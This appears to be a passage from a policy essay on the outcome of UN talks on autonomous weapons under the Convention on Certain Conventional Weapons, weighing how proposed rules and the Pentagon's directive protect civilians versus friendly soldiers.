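Before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and refused to accept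 the word "negotiate" on the last. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

The experts who draft this instrument can recommend that it become a binding protocol, but no country has to agree. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. Both descriptions are fair. The mandate goes further than earlier ones, which covered only drafting elements of a possible instrument, but it keeps the consensus rule that had caused much of the delay.

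Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already using this technology and that waiting puts civilians at risk. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In earlier rounds of talks, both argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient, and American diplomats added that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate.

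Almost all of this debate is about civilians. The laws of war mostly protect people who aren't fighting. An army that shells its own platoon by mistake has usually broken no treaty, but it already has strong reasons to avoid doing so. The lack of a treaty therefore matters much less to a weapon's operators than how their army designs, tests and uses the weapon. Some of the Red Cross's proposals would still help them. A ban on unpredictable weapons would protect the people nearest to one, and a ban on targeting people would protect friendly infantry, though not the crew of a friendly jet.

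The Pentagon's directive is more evenly balanced. Its definition of an unintended engagement covers friendly soldiers as well as civilians, while its provisions on tampering and interference mainly protect the weapon's owner. Of the six numbered questions in Gallego's letter, only the first is solely about friendly fire against American troops. One covers both friendly fire and harm to civilians, two are about civilians, and two are about allies and access to their territory. Many safeguards, including limits on time and area, protect both soldiers and civilians. Their interests diverge when an army protects its soldiers by sending autonomous weapons far behind enemy lines, where the most likely victims of a faulty classifier are civilians, who have no way to stop the weapon.
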